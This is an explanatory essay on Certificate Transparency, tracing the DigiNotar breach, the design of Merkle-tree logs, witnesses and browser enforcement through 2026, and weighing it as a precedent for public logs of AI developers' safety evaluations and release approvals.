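# Certificate Transparency as a precedent for public logs of AI safety records

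## Website certificates, AI safety records and the case for comparing them

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Engineers at Google began work on it in 2011, after an intruder broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and used its systems to forge certificates for Google, Skype, the CIA and dozens of other names. Anyone can read the logs and search them for certificates that should not exist. Chrome, Safari and Firefox now reject a website's certificate if there is no evidence that it was logged.

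The companies that build the most capable AI systems keep safety records showing which dangerous abilities they tested a model for, what they found, and who approved its release. Outsiders see some of these records and have to trust the companies about the rest. Before Certificate Transparency (CT), browser users had to place similar trust in the companies that sign website certificates, which makes CT worth examining as a precedent.

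### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Someone who types a bank's address into a browser needs to know that the computer at the other end belongs to the bank. The traffic passes through equipment that other people control, such as a café's router or a national internet provider's network, and any of those people could divert it to an imitation of the bank's site. Encryption alone does not protect the customer, because the imitation site can use it too, and whoever runs that site can read what the customer sends.

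The remedy uses two mathematical tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash, so two people who compute the same hash can be confident that they hold the same file without sending it to each other.

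A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. To sign a document, the signer computes its hash and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits this exact document and was made with the matching private key. The check does not show whether the document is true or whether the key's rightful owner signed it.

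A certificate is a signed file stating that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given website. It is signed by a certificate authority (CA), which is supposed to check who controls the website before signing. The check is often modest, and may consist only of emailing a code to an administrator's address at the site and waiting for someone to send it back. When a browser connects to the website, the server presents its certificate, and the browser verifies the CA's signature using its stored copy of the CA's public key. The server must also prove that it has the private key matching the one in the certificate. Both steps are completed within a fraction of a second, without the user noticing.

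Browser and operating system makers choose which CA keys their software holds. Each maker's root program is the team and rules it uses to decide which CAs to trust. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs one, and so do Google, Apple and Microsoft. If a root program drops a CA, websites that bought certificates from that CA stop working for the browser's users until they buy new ones from another CA.

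Ben Laurie, one of CT's designers, writes in *Certificate Transparency* that there are several hundred trusted CAs and that any of them can vouch for any domain name. Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful CA, a careless one could still issue a certificate for the bank's domain to someone else.

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar started in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it was selling website certificates, running the systems behind legally binding electronic signatures, and issuing certificates for the Dutch government's online services. *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's final report on the break-in (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traced the intruder's first foothold to DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011. The intruder then tunnelled through the office network and on 1 July reached the segment that held the eight certificate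 authority servers. The first signing attempts failed, but one succeeded on 10 July, when a server issued a certificate covering every address under google.com. By midnight that server alone had issued 85 forged certificates.

*DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, Fox-IT's interim report (Prins, 2011), lists the names on the 531 known forged certificates. They include 26 certificates for google.com and its subdomains, 22 for Skype, 25 for the CIA's website, 14 for the anonymity network Tor, and 17 for the site from which Firefox users download add-ons. Another 187 imitated the names of other CAs' root certificates, though none of those that Fox-IT recovered could have signed further certificates. DigiNotar's genuine keys had signed all of the forged certificates, so a browser that verified the signature found nothing wrong. "Misissuance" is therefore a more precise term than "forgery".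 It means signing a certificate that breaks the rules, such as one the website's owner never asked for.

DigiNotar's staff found out on 19 July, more or less by luck, when they restored a routine automated test that had stopped working. The test flagged certificates that had no counterpart in the company's administrative records. Staff revoked 128 certificates immediately, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. They also hired a security firm, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem. They did not tell Mozilla, although some of the forged certificates were for Mozilla's site.

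They had missed at least one Google certificate. From 4 August an attacker used it on a large scale in Iran to divert people trying to reach Google to an imitation site, where the attacker could capture their passwords and read their mail. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses among the victims, about 95 per cent of them Iranian. This count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since many people can share an address.

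That count comes from a second safeguard, which also failed. A browser that receives a certificate can check with the CA whether it is still valid. DigiNotar's server returned "good" for the forged Google certificate 654,313 times. It was following the standard of the day, under which the reply was "good" for any serial number the CA had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of issuing. DigiNotar began treating unknown serial numbers as revoked only on 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice.

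A Gmail user in Iran exposed the forgery on 28 August by posting a browser warning on a Google support forum. The user was running Chrome, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's sites. Most websites had no such protection. By then the first forgery was 49 days old, and DigiNotar had known about the break-in for 40 days. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within about a week, the Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, and a court in Haarlem declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. The removal also caused disruption, because so many Dutch public services used DigiNotar certificates. Laurie's examples include buying and selling cars, clearing customs electronically and purchasing electricity on the international market.

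### Why nobody could list what DigiNotar had signed

Even with full access to the building, Fox-IT could not establish how many certificates the intruder had obtained. DigiNotar's logging software ran on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had deleted database records. The log on the server for government certificates had a gap of about eight hours. The figure of 531 comes from surviving log entries. Fox-IT found 332 of those certificates, and the Gmail user had supplied one more. The other 198 are known only from the log. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no certificate, which may be further forgeries or the result of software errors. Hoogstraaten and colleagues called the total "unverifiable" and warned that a clean log on these machines did not rule out an intrusion. An intruder could have backed up the database, signed more certificates,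 and then restored the old copy.

Outsiders had much less evidence. A CA gives a certificate to whoever requested it, and in 2011 it had no general duty to show it to anyone else. Researchers scanned the web and collected the certificates they found, and Mozilla used one such collection, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, to find and warn DigiNotar's customers. But a scan of Google's real servers returns Google's real certificate. The forged one appears only on connections that the attacker intercepts, so the victims are best placed to see it, but they have little reason to check.

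Auditors were supposed to fill this gap. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) had attested that DigiNotar's services, including certificate generation and revocation, met a European standard for CAs. The attestation ran from November 2010 to November 2013, with yearly follow-up audits, so it was in force throughout the break-in. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center's summary of findings by the Dutch telecoms regulator OPTA, DigiNotar had departed from that standard on quite a few points and had broken Dutch law. It is hard to say how much a better audit would have caught. An audit of procedures can find a weak password, but it does not give website owners a list of the certificates issued in their names.

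The root programs also relied on assurances. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) recounts that the Dutch government's computer emergency team had judged the government certificates unaffected, and Mozilla exempted them from the removal at the government's request. Days later, the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew the assessment, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

Mozilla said it removed DigiNotar entirely because the company had not notified it, nobody could know how many forgeries existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla compared DigiNotar with Comodo, another CA from which an intruder had obtained certificates earlier that year. Comodo reported the incident immediately, and Mozilla blocked those certificates but kept Comodo in its root program. Mozilla concluded that "the integrity of the SSL system cannot be maintained in secrecy", SSL being the older name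 for the encryption that websites use.

Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, instead emphasises a lack of oversight, too little attention to security and risk, and the absence of an effective plan for limiting the damage. Prins's findings support this reading. The web servers were unpatched, the machines Fox-IT examined had no antivirus software, and one easily guessed password opened every CA server. A public list of certificates would have fixed none of these problems. It could have shortened the 49 days if the forgeries had been on it, because Google would have recognised a google.com certificate that it had never requested. *Certificate Transparency*, the standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2013, likewise states that the logs do not prevent misissuance but let the parties named in certificates detect it.

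### The records AI developers keep

Several AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish a safety framework, which is a policy for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. A framework typically names a few kinds of danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For each, it describes a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards and what the developer promises to do if a model reaches that level.

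The developer runs tests to find out whether a model has reached it. An evaluation run is one execution of a defined test on one identified version of a model. In a cyberattack test, for instance, staff might give the model a simulated company network and record how far it gets. The score depends on the model and also on its instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts, and whether staff have switched off its safeguards. Because a model changes during development, a developer may run the same test many times on many versions and get a range of results.

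An approval is a recorded decision by a named person or body that a model may move to a further stage of use, for example from the research team to all staff, or from staff to paying customers. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model, reports selected test results and explains why the developer considers the release acceptable under its framework.

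Outsiders can read the framework and the system card, which companies publish partly by choice and partly because the law now requires it. Companies generally keep the full set of evaluation runs private, along with the records of who signed off, when, on what evidence, and over whose objections. Some developers let outside organisations test a model before release, but these testers normally see only what the developer gives them access to, often under terms that limit what they may publish.

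When a system card reports that a model fell below the framework's threshold for cyberattacks, a reader usually cannot tell how many test runs the result is based on, whether any of them exceeded the threshold, or whether staff tested the same version that customers received. Nor can the reader check that the approval came after the results. The developer may have done everything correctly, but, as in the certificate system of 2011, the public relies on an organisation's own statement that it followed its checks, and that organisation holds the records that would support the statement.

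The comparison has limits. An intruder forged DigiNotar's certificates, whereas the worry about AI developers is more often that they themselves will leave out an inconvenient result or write up a decision after the fact. A certificate also names a website, whose owner can easily tell whether the certificate is genuine, while an evaluation run has no equivalent owner who could recognize a false record.

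Some features of CT may not carry over to a public log of evaluation runs and approvals, because the entries would be longer and less uniform than certificates, and some would be dangerous to publish.

The other question is who would enforce it. In 2011, browser makers punished DigiNotar, a CA, by removing it from their products. A commenter under Mozilla's announcement complained that the organisation was acting as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. The removal was enough to put DigiNotar out of business. It is much less clear who, if anyone, could do the same to an AI developer.

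## How a public log proves that its past entries are unchanged, 2011–2013

Two months after DigiNotar's bankruptcy, Google engineers Laurie and Langley (2011) proposed a public list of certificates in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability*. They wanted to make it "impossible (or at least very difficult)" for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the domain's owner finding out.

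The operator of a public log can cheat or, like DigiNotar, lose control of its own records. If the public had to trust the operator as it had trusted CAs, little would have changed. Laurie and Langley therefore wanted a log whose operator nobody had to trust, because any reader could detect it altering the log. They based the log on the Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in the 1970s.

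### A tree of eight entries

RFC 6962, the standard that Laurie, Langley and their colleague Emilia Käsper completed in June 2013, defines the tree exactly. The tree uses the hash function SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes long.

In a log of eight certificates, for example, the server hashes each certificate together with its submission time, which gives eight hashes, H1 to H8. It then joins H1 and H2 end to end and hashes the result to get H12. It does the same with the other pairs to get H34, H56 and H78. It joins and hashes those four in pairs to get H1234 and H5678, then combines these two in the same way into a single hash, the root.

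```
                    root
                /          \
           H1234            H5678
          /     \          /     \
       H12      H34      H56      H78
       / \      / \      / \      / \
      H1 H2    H3 H4    H5 H6    H7 H8
      |  |     |  |     |  |     |  |
      1  2     3  4     5  6     7  8
```

The hash of an entry d is SHA-256(0x00 || d), and the hash above a left branch L and a right branch R is SHA-256(0x01 || L || R), where || means joining end to end. Without the leading 0x00 or 0x01 byte, an operator could present H1 and H2 joined together as a single log entry. That entry's hash would equal H12, so one root would fit two different lists.

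A log rarely holds eight entries, or any other power of two. For other sizes, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, so a log of six splits into four and two. The number of entries thus fixes the tree's shape, and two people who hold the same entries in the same order always compute the same root.

If anyone changes even one character of certificate 3, H3 changes, and so do H34, H1234 and the root. A reader who has kept the 32-byte root can therefore detect a change to any entry.

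### Three hashes for inclusion, one for consistency

With an inclusion proof, a reader who has certificate 3 and the root can check that the certificate is in the log using three hashes (H4, H12 and H5678), instead of downloading all eight entries and rebuilding the tree. The reader computes H3 from the certificate, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678. If the result equals the root, certificate 3 is in the tree. To fake a proof for a certificate that is not there, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which SHA-256 makes impractical.

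A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's. Suppose the reader noted the root, H1234, when the log had only four entries. The log now has eight entries and a new root, and the operator sends one hash, H5678. The reader combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the reader knows that the first four entries are unaltered and in the same order, without having looked at any of them. If the operator had swapped certificate 2 for another, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash, and no value sent in place of H5678 would make the result match the new root.

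The proof is simplest when the log grows from four entries to eight. When it grows from six to eight, the three hashes in the proof are H1234, H56 and H78. The reader combines the first two to check the old root, then uses all three to compute the new one.

These proofs stay short because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. Twenty doublings take a log from one entry to 1,048,576, so an inclusion proof for a log of about a million certificates needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For a billion certificates, it needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than an inclusion proof for the same log.

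Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, proved that these checks work as the designers intended. An operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash to pass off two sets of entries under one root, prove the inclusion of an absent entry, or prove consistency between two logs when the later one does not begin with the earlier one. They also showed that a malicious reader cannot frame an honest operator for leaving out an entry, provided that nobody can forge the operator's signature. Their proofs do not assume that the entries are certificates, so the same guarantees would hold for a log of evaluation runs.

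### Why the designers settled for a promise

In the 2011 plan, a website's operator would send a new certificate to a log, wait for the log's next periodic signature, and then collect an inclusion proof. The website would send the proof to every browser that connected. Each batch of new entries would have its own tree, and a footnote suggested building a second tree over the successive roots.

Laurie's co-author Adam Langley explained some of the constraints in a blog post a week later. A browser cannot pause to consult a log, because hotel networks and firewalls often block everything except the website itself, which is the only machine the browser can count on reaching. Whatever the browser needs therefore has to arrive with the certificate. The scheme also had to be easy for website operators, because the designers meant to make it compulsory for all of them eventually. So the designers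 reluctantly dropped short-lived log signatures, which would have let logs withdraw bad certificates by ceasing to sign them, but would have required many websites to fetch a new proof almost every day.

The wait for a log's proof was also dropped. To stay available, a log runs on machines in several places, and those machines have to agree on the order of new entries before anyone can compute a root. Laurie wrote in 2014 that this is usually quick but could take hours or even days during an outage, and that CAs found the delay unacceptable. A log could also have withheld its proof until monitors, who read a log's entries to find bad ones, had seen the certificate and had time to object. That would have caught some misissuance before it did harm, but the wait would have been even longer.

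The first draft that Laurie, Langley and Käsper submitted to the IETF, in September 2012, replaced the proof with a promise. It also replaced the separate trees with a single tree that keeps growing, which makes consistency proofs possible across a log's whole life. RFC 6962 kept both changes.

### How a certificate gets into a log

The promise created what Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide for people building such logs, describes as a chicken-and-egg problem. The simplest place for evidence of logging is inside the certificate, because websites then need no new software. But adding the evidence changes the certificate, so it would no longer match the version in the log.

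RFC 6962 solves this with a precertificate, a file that the CA signs after checking who controls the website. It has the contents of the intended certificate plus a marker, the poison extension, that makes browsers reject it, so it can't be used to impersonate a website. The standard treats misissuance of a precertificate as equal to misissuance of the certificate itself, so a CA cannot excuse a bad one by saying that it never issued the final version.

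The CA sends the precertificate to one or more logs. Each log's server checks that the signatures lead back to a CA on the log's published list, which keeps out spam. It also stores the whole chain of signatures so that the CA cannot later disown the entry. The server does not check whether the certificate should have been issued.

The log then immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which identifies the log, gives the time to the millisecond, and carries the log operator's signature over the certificate's contents. By issuing an SCT, the operator promises to add the entry to the tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. In 2014, Laurie expected that this would need to be at least some hours and perhaps a couple of days. It is now usually 24 hours, according to the Certificate Transparency project's website.

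After receiving the SCTs, the CA puts them into the final certificate in place of the poison marker, signs the certificate, and delivers it to the website's owner. The browser later verifies each SCT with its stored copy of the log's public key, much as it verifies the CA's signature, so it does not need to contact the log.

When the log's server adds a new entry to the tree, it computes a new root and signs it together with the time and the number of entries. Readers keep and compare these signed tree heads. The operator must be able to produce one no older than the maximum merge delay, even if no new entries have arrived.

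Between the SCT and the merge, a browser will accept a certificate that no monitor can yet see. An honest log operator adds the entry within a day or so, but one colluding with an attacker could issue the SCT and never add it. Laurie's main defence was to require SCTs from several logs, so that an attacker would have to control the CA and every one of those logs, or their keys. Browser makers would decide how many SCTs to require.

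Browsers could also ask for an inclusion proof later. If the operator cannot supply one after the deadline, the SCT is signed evidence that the operator broke its promise. But a browser that asks a log about a single certificate reveals which website its user visited. RFC 6962 suggests asking a trusted intermediary, or asking about a batch of certificates at once. Andrew Ayer, reviewing the possible methods on agwa.name (2018), called checking SCTs "a rather elusive problem in practice".

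The IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) would eliminate the promise. Each CA would keep a log of everything it issues, and a certificate would consist of an inclusion proof, the CA's signature on the log, and signatures from outside parties who had checked the log. This is close to Laurie and Langley's original idea.

### Split views and witnesses

Readers check inclusion and consistency proofs against roots they get from the operator. A dishonest operator can exploit this by keeping two trees.

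Suppose a certificate authority has issued a false certificate for a bank, and the log's operator is complicit. The operator keeps two trees, with the false certificate as entry 8 in the first and something harmless in its place in the second. The operator shows the first tree to the victims' browsers and the second to the bank. The browsers can ask for an inclusion proof and get a valid one, and the bank reads all eight entries and finds nothing wrong. Each tree's consistency proofs also remain valid as it grows. Showing different histories to different readers in this way is called a split view, and no reader can detect it alone.

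Two readers can detect that a log's operator has shown them conflicting versions of the log by comparing their signed tree heads. If the tree heads cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the operator's signatures prove the fraud. If one tree head covers more entries than the other, the readers can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator will be unable to produce if the versions conflict.

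In 2011, Laurie and Langley conceded that a CA and a log working together could fool users in the short term, but argued that a log could do it only once before everyone stopped trusting it. That argument depends on someone comparing the signed tree heads that different users receive. RFC 6962 (2013) says that everyone who uses a log should "gossip", or exchange signed tree heads, but leaves the method to a later document. Laurie wrote a year later that every task in the system was straightforward except gossip. One idea was for browsers to pass a few tree heads to each website they visited and pick up a few in return. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) develops protocols for such exchanges and assumes an attacker who may also plant malicious browsers and websites to degrade them. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that direct communication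 between users is hard to implement and does not scale, and assigns the task to witnesses instead.

A witness checks a log's integrity but does not evaluate the content of its entries. It stores the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness adds its own signature, called a cosignature, only if the operator supplies a valid consistency proof from the old tree head to the new. One cosignature is only weak evidence against split views. A participant on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that runs such logs, pointed out in 2022 that it means only that nobody has shown that witness a conflicting version.

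The protection comes from requiring cosignatures from several witnesses. If browsers accept a tree head only with cosignatures from three of five named witnesses, an operator who maintains two histories needs three cosignatures on each. That makes six in total, so at least one witness has to sign both. An honest witness will refuse, because no consistency proof connects the two histories. A rule of four out of five would require at least three witnesses to cheat, while a rule of two out of five would require none and so give no protection against this attack. A rule that requires enough witnesses also stops the fraud before a browser is deceived, whereas gossip can only expose it later.

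Witnesses were not part of the 2013 design, and they are still scarce. *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post on the verifiable-logs website transparency.dev, counts 15 small devices held by custodians around the world. A single team, TrustFabric, operates the network, which limits its independence. The post names six logs that an earlier version of the network watched, none of them a certificate log. In April 2026 Google was still preparing its production witness, according to transparency.dev. For certificates, the defence against split views has therefore depended largely on the chance that someone would compare tree heads, and on the need for an attacker to corrupt several logs at once.

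### What "verifying a log" can mean

People who say they have verified a log may have done any of four things. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, lists them and warns that it is easy to do some and assume the rest are done.

| Check | What someone has to compare | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | One entry, plus a short proof, with a signed root | The operator did not log an entry as promised |
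| Consistency | An older root with a newer one | The operator changed or removed past entries |
| Same view for all | The roots that different readers were given | The operator keeps more than one history |
| Whether the entries are good | Every entry with facts from outside the log | Whoever made the entry did something wrong |

The first three test the log's operator. They can all succeed on a log full of false statements, since, in transparency.dev's words, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." If logs had existed in July 2011 and the intruder at DigiNotar had submitted the forged google.com certificate to one, the log would have included it, unaltered and visible to everyone, even though it was a forgery.

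Who can tell a good entry from a bad one depends on what the entries contain. With certificates, only the domain owner can be sure whether an entry is good. The Go programming language team runs a log that records a hash for each published version of a software package. Anyone can search it for a version with two different hashes, which would mean that some users received different code. Free software already exists for the first three checks, and a log of evaluation runs could use it with little change, but its designers would still have to work out who can recognize a false entry.

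The fourth check takes the most work. A log can efficiently prove that an entry is present, but *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) describes proving that an entry is absent as impractical. A bank that searches a log's website for certificates in its name therefore cannot tell whether the results are complete. To be sure, the bank or someone it trusts has to download every entry and compute the root from them. Laurie and Langley expected from the start that companies would offer this as a service.

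Dowling and colleagues reviewed threats to CT and set aside those that no proof could address. A monitor might find a false certificate and fail to tell the domain's owner, which they considered a matter for contracts. A CA might refuse to revoke a certificate after the owner complains. A CA might also never submit a certificate to a log, leaving no entry to check. RFC 6962 requires browsers to reject certificates without a valid SCT, but in June 2013 no browser did.

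## How browsers made logging compulsory, 2013–2026

Google opened the first certificate log in March 2013, and for almost two years a CA could ignore it without penalty. A voluntary log offers little protection against a break-in like DigiNotar's, because the intruder has no reason to submit the forged certificates. Even a log holding 99 per cent of the world's certificates could lack these forgeries, which domain owners most need to see.

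Browser makers dealt with this by making unlogged certificates useless. Once browsers reject every certificate without signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from the logs, a certificate authority (CA) that skips the logs will soon get complaints from website owners whose certificates don't work. An intruder who takes over a CA can either log a forged certificate, where the real domain owner may find it, or keep it out of the logs, in which case browsers will refuse it.

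Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* depends on this incentive. Chrome refuses to validate an unlogged certificate and shows the visitor a full-page warning instead of the website. Google does not count an unlogged certificate as misissuance or as a breach of its root program's rules, so nobody has to investigate the CA or agree on a penalty.

### From one type of certificate to all of them

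Browser makers brought in the requirement over about a decade.

| In force from | Browser | Certificates that need SCTs |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chrome | New extended-validation certificates |
| June 2016 | Chrome | All new ones from the CA Symantec |
| April 2018 | Chrome | All new ones |
| October 2018 | Safari and other Apple software | All new ones |
| February 2025 | Firefox on desktop computers | All |
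| November 2025 | Firefox on Android | All |

Before issuing an extended-validation certificate, a CA also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the website. Browsers then displayed that organisation's name beside the address. The first penalty was mild, because Chrome stopped displaying the name if the certificate was unlogged but still opened the site. The 2016 rule was a sanction on Symantec for issuing certificates without the domain owners' knowledge.

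In October 2016 Ryan Sleevi of Google announced that Chrome would extend the requirement to all new certificates in October 2017, a deadline Google later moved to April 2018. Böck reported in *Certificate Transparency for all new certs, backdoors in primes* (2016) that most certificates were already in the logs, so the rule mainly affected the rest.

Apple followed in October 2018 and, according to DigiCert (2018), used Chrome's list of approved logs. In April 2021 it raised the minimum from two SCTs to three for certificates valid for more than 180 days. Apple had announced the change months ahead, but Hardenize, a company that monitors website security, still found CAs, most often GoDaddy, issuing such certificates with only two. These certificates met Chrome's policy but not Apple's. Google adopted the three-SCT minimum a year later.

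Firefox users waited almost seven years longer than Chrome users for their browser to require logging. They benefited indirectly in the meantime, because CAs were logging certificates to meet Chrome's requirement, but an attacker could still have used an unlogged forged certificate against them.

Chrome now requires two SCTs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one. The SCTs must come from different logs run by at least two operators, and at least one of the logs must still have Google's approval when the browser checks. The rule covers only CAs that browsers trust by default, so a company can run a private CA for its internal sites without logging anything.

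### How browser makers police the logs

Google and Apple each run a program for approving logs, because a dishonest or unreliable log would undermine the system. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, a new operator files an application on a public issue tracker and declares that it is independent of every existing operator. Google then monitors the log for a trial period. It asks the operator to accept a Google root certificate so that Google can submit test entries and time how long they take to appear.

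After approving a log, Google adds it to a list that it sends to Chrome every day. A copy of Chrome with an old list would not recognise the new log and would reject good certificates that relied on it. Chrome therefore stops checking SCTs if its list is more than 70 days old. Seventy days after a log is added, every copy either has the log on its list or has stopped checking, so CAs can use the log safely. People with badly outdated browsers lose the protection. Firefox has the same 70-day limit, as Tong noted in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* (2026).

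Approved logs have to stay available. Google used to measure only whether a log could supply its latest signed tree head. Ibarra Lopez (2023) told operators about the coming change in *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*, and since March 2024 Google has required almost every function of a log to work 99 per cent of the time over 90 days, which allows a little under 22 hours of downtime. Apple also requires 99 per cent. Both companies cap the maximum merge delay at 24 hours for logs built to the 2013 standard and forbid operators from presenting conflicting versions of the tree.

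Google retires a log for serious or repeated violations, meaning that Chrome accepts no new SCTs from it. Google cannot tell an accidental violation from a deliberate one, so it puts both in the highest severity category in its guide to the life cycle of logs. Cloudflare, which runs the Nimbus logs, wrote in 2025 that a single flipped bit, caused by failing hardware or a cosmic ray, had been enough to disqualify a log. An operator cannot undo the damage by restoring the previous software, because readers may already hold an incorrect signed tree head.

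Retiring a log would break many websites if each certificate depended on one log. Suppose a certificate carries SCTs from logs A and B, and Google retires A. Chrome still accepts the certificate, because A signed its SCT before the retirement and B is still in good standing. If Google also retires B, the certificate stops working and the website's owner has to replace it. Requiring two operators reduces the chance that one company's outage or decision to stop running logs will cause this. Laurie's original reason for using several logs, the risk of a colluding operator, also still applies.

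### Two overloaded logs

In October 2016 Google's Aviator log broke Google's rules. A large number of certificates had arrived in a short time, and Böck reported that the log could not add them fast enough. Such delays mainly harm domain owners, because a forged certificate can work for longer before monitors can see it. Cloudflare called missed merge deadlines "not uncommon". Its own logs had a long outage in November 2023, when their data centre lost all power.

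*Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) describes a similar flood at a newer log, Tuscolo2026h2, in August 2026. Someone who copies certificates between logs increased Tuscolo's traffic from about 20 submissions a second to between 100 and 400. The log checks each submission against a database of earlier ones, which the operators had not tuned for such a load. About 24 hours later, the process that adds new entries to the tree began to stall, waiting up to 30 seconds at a time behind incoming requests. The log rejected most submissions for half an hour and recovered as soon as staff blocked the sender's addresses. Valsorda's phone had run out of battery overnight, so a colleague handled the alarm alone.

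Every certificate Tuscolo accepted was in the tree within its 60-second limit, although the log published between one and three tree heads late. Monitors could read it throughout. A CA whose certificate was refused could have used another log, and website visitors would not have noticed, since browsers do not contact logs. Tuscolo failed more safely than Aviator because its software, Sunlight, does not sign an SCT until the entry is in the published tree. When the log is overloaded, it refuses certificates instead of issuing SCTs for entries it cannot publish in time.

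### Google's several roles

Google wrote the rules that Aviator broke. It makes Chrome, operates logs and owns a CA, Google Trust Services. Until 2022, Chrome required at least one SCT from a Google-run log, so other CAs needed Google's signature to issue a certificate that worked in Chrome.

*Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) traces the rule to the early shortage of log operators. The rule guaranteed that Google controlled at least one log, but everyone else had to trust Google to run that log honestly. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that the rule would end for certificates issued from 15 April 2022, which could use logs from any two independent operators. O'Brien's reasons were that logs had become more reliable, that Google could now respond quickly to problems with them, and that it had introduced SCT auditing, which checks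 whether log operators have included the certificates they promised to include.

Google still chooses which logs count in Chrome, and its policy lets it remove one "at any time, and for any reason". Apple's separate policy limits this power. CAs want their certificates to work everywhere, so they follow whichever policy is stricter, as they did after Apple's change in 2021. Either company can therefore tighten the requirements alone, but both would have to relax their policies before CAs could do less.

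### Logs made of files

By 2025, CAs and others had logged more than 17 billion certificates, but Cloudflare counted only six organisations running the logs. It warned that losing one or two logs could destabilise the system. The 2013 design was expensive to run because each log's server had to answer tens of millions of individual requests a day, computing each answer from a database of 5 to 10 terabytes. Shorter certificate lifetimes will add to the load, since every renewal creates a new entry. The maximum lifetime is due to fall from 398 days in 2020 to 47 days by March 2029.

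In May 2024, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that also runs logs, announced a cheaper log design, specified as static-ct-api, along with the Sunlight software. These logs publish their entries and hashes as ordinary files, called tiles. Readers download the tiles they need and compute the proofs themselves. Standard file storage can serve the tiles, and servers around the world can hold copies.

The new design also shortens the time between issuing an SCT and publishing the entry in the tree. The log must fix an entry's position before it signs the SCT, and the SCT includes that position, which makes it easier to check later that the entry is there. An operator could still publish the entry slightly after signing the SCT, so Google allows these logs a merge delay of up to one minute.

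Cloudflare wrote its own version, Azul, to run across its global network instead of in one data centre. At first it could add only 20 to 30 entries a second, while Cloudflare's existing log was receiving about 70. After engineers divided the work among more processes, Azul handled more than 500.

Chrome began accepting SCTs from tiled logs in March 2025. Each certificate still needed an SCT from a log of the older type, in case the tiled logs failed under real traffic (DeBlasio, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, 2025). Google's current policy no longer requires this.

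### Merkle Tree Certificates

A larger redesign is under way because a powerful quantum computer would break today's signatures, and the replacements are much bigger. An ML-DSA-44 signature, one standard post-quantum type, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common type used now. A website typically sends at least four signatures with its certificate: the CA's, one vouching for the CA's own key, and one in each of two SCTs. With ML-DSA-44, those four would take up almost 10 kilobytes on each new connection.

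Merkle Tree Certificates replace most of these signatures with an inclusion proof from the CA's own log. One signature on the tree may cover millions of certificates. ISRG, the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, says that "a certificate cannot exist outside the Merkle tree", so a CA can no longer issue a certificate without first logging it.

The certificates come in two forms, which *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) calls "slow" and "fast". The slow form carries signatures on the tree, and a website can use it immediately. The fast form usually becomes available a couple of hours later. By then Chrome may already have received the relevant tree's root from Google's servers, so the website needs to send only the short inclusion proof.

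A CA could still keep a tree that no outsider ever saw. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@*, says that Chrome will therefore require slow certificates to carry a second signature from a mirror, a server that keeps a public copy of the CA's log and must be run by a different organisation. For fast certificates, Google's servers will check that mirrors hold the log before Chrome trusts the tree. Slides from Chrome's team on transparency.dev had listed other options, including one in which Google's signature would be enough. That option would have made the certificates smallest but left no independent mirrors.

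One mirror makes a certificate public but does not rule out a split view. A dishonest CA could send different versions of its log to two mirrors, and Chrome would accept certificates from either version. Monitors would have to read both mirrors to find every certificate. Apple plans to require three signatures, according to Ivezic in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026), which would make a split view harder to create.

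DeBlasio acknowledged that finding enough log capacity had been difficult for years, because organisations have few incentives to run a log. Under the new system, Google will initially expect every CA to operate a mirror that all the others can use. CAs will therefore have to help run the public record as a condition of doing business, whereas CT had relied largely on volunteers.

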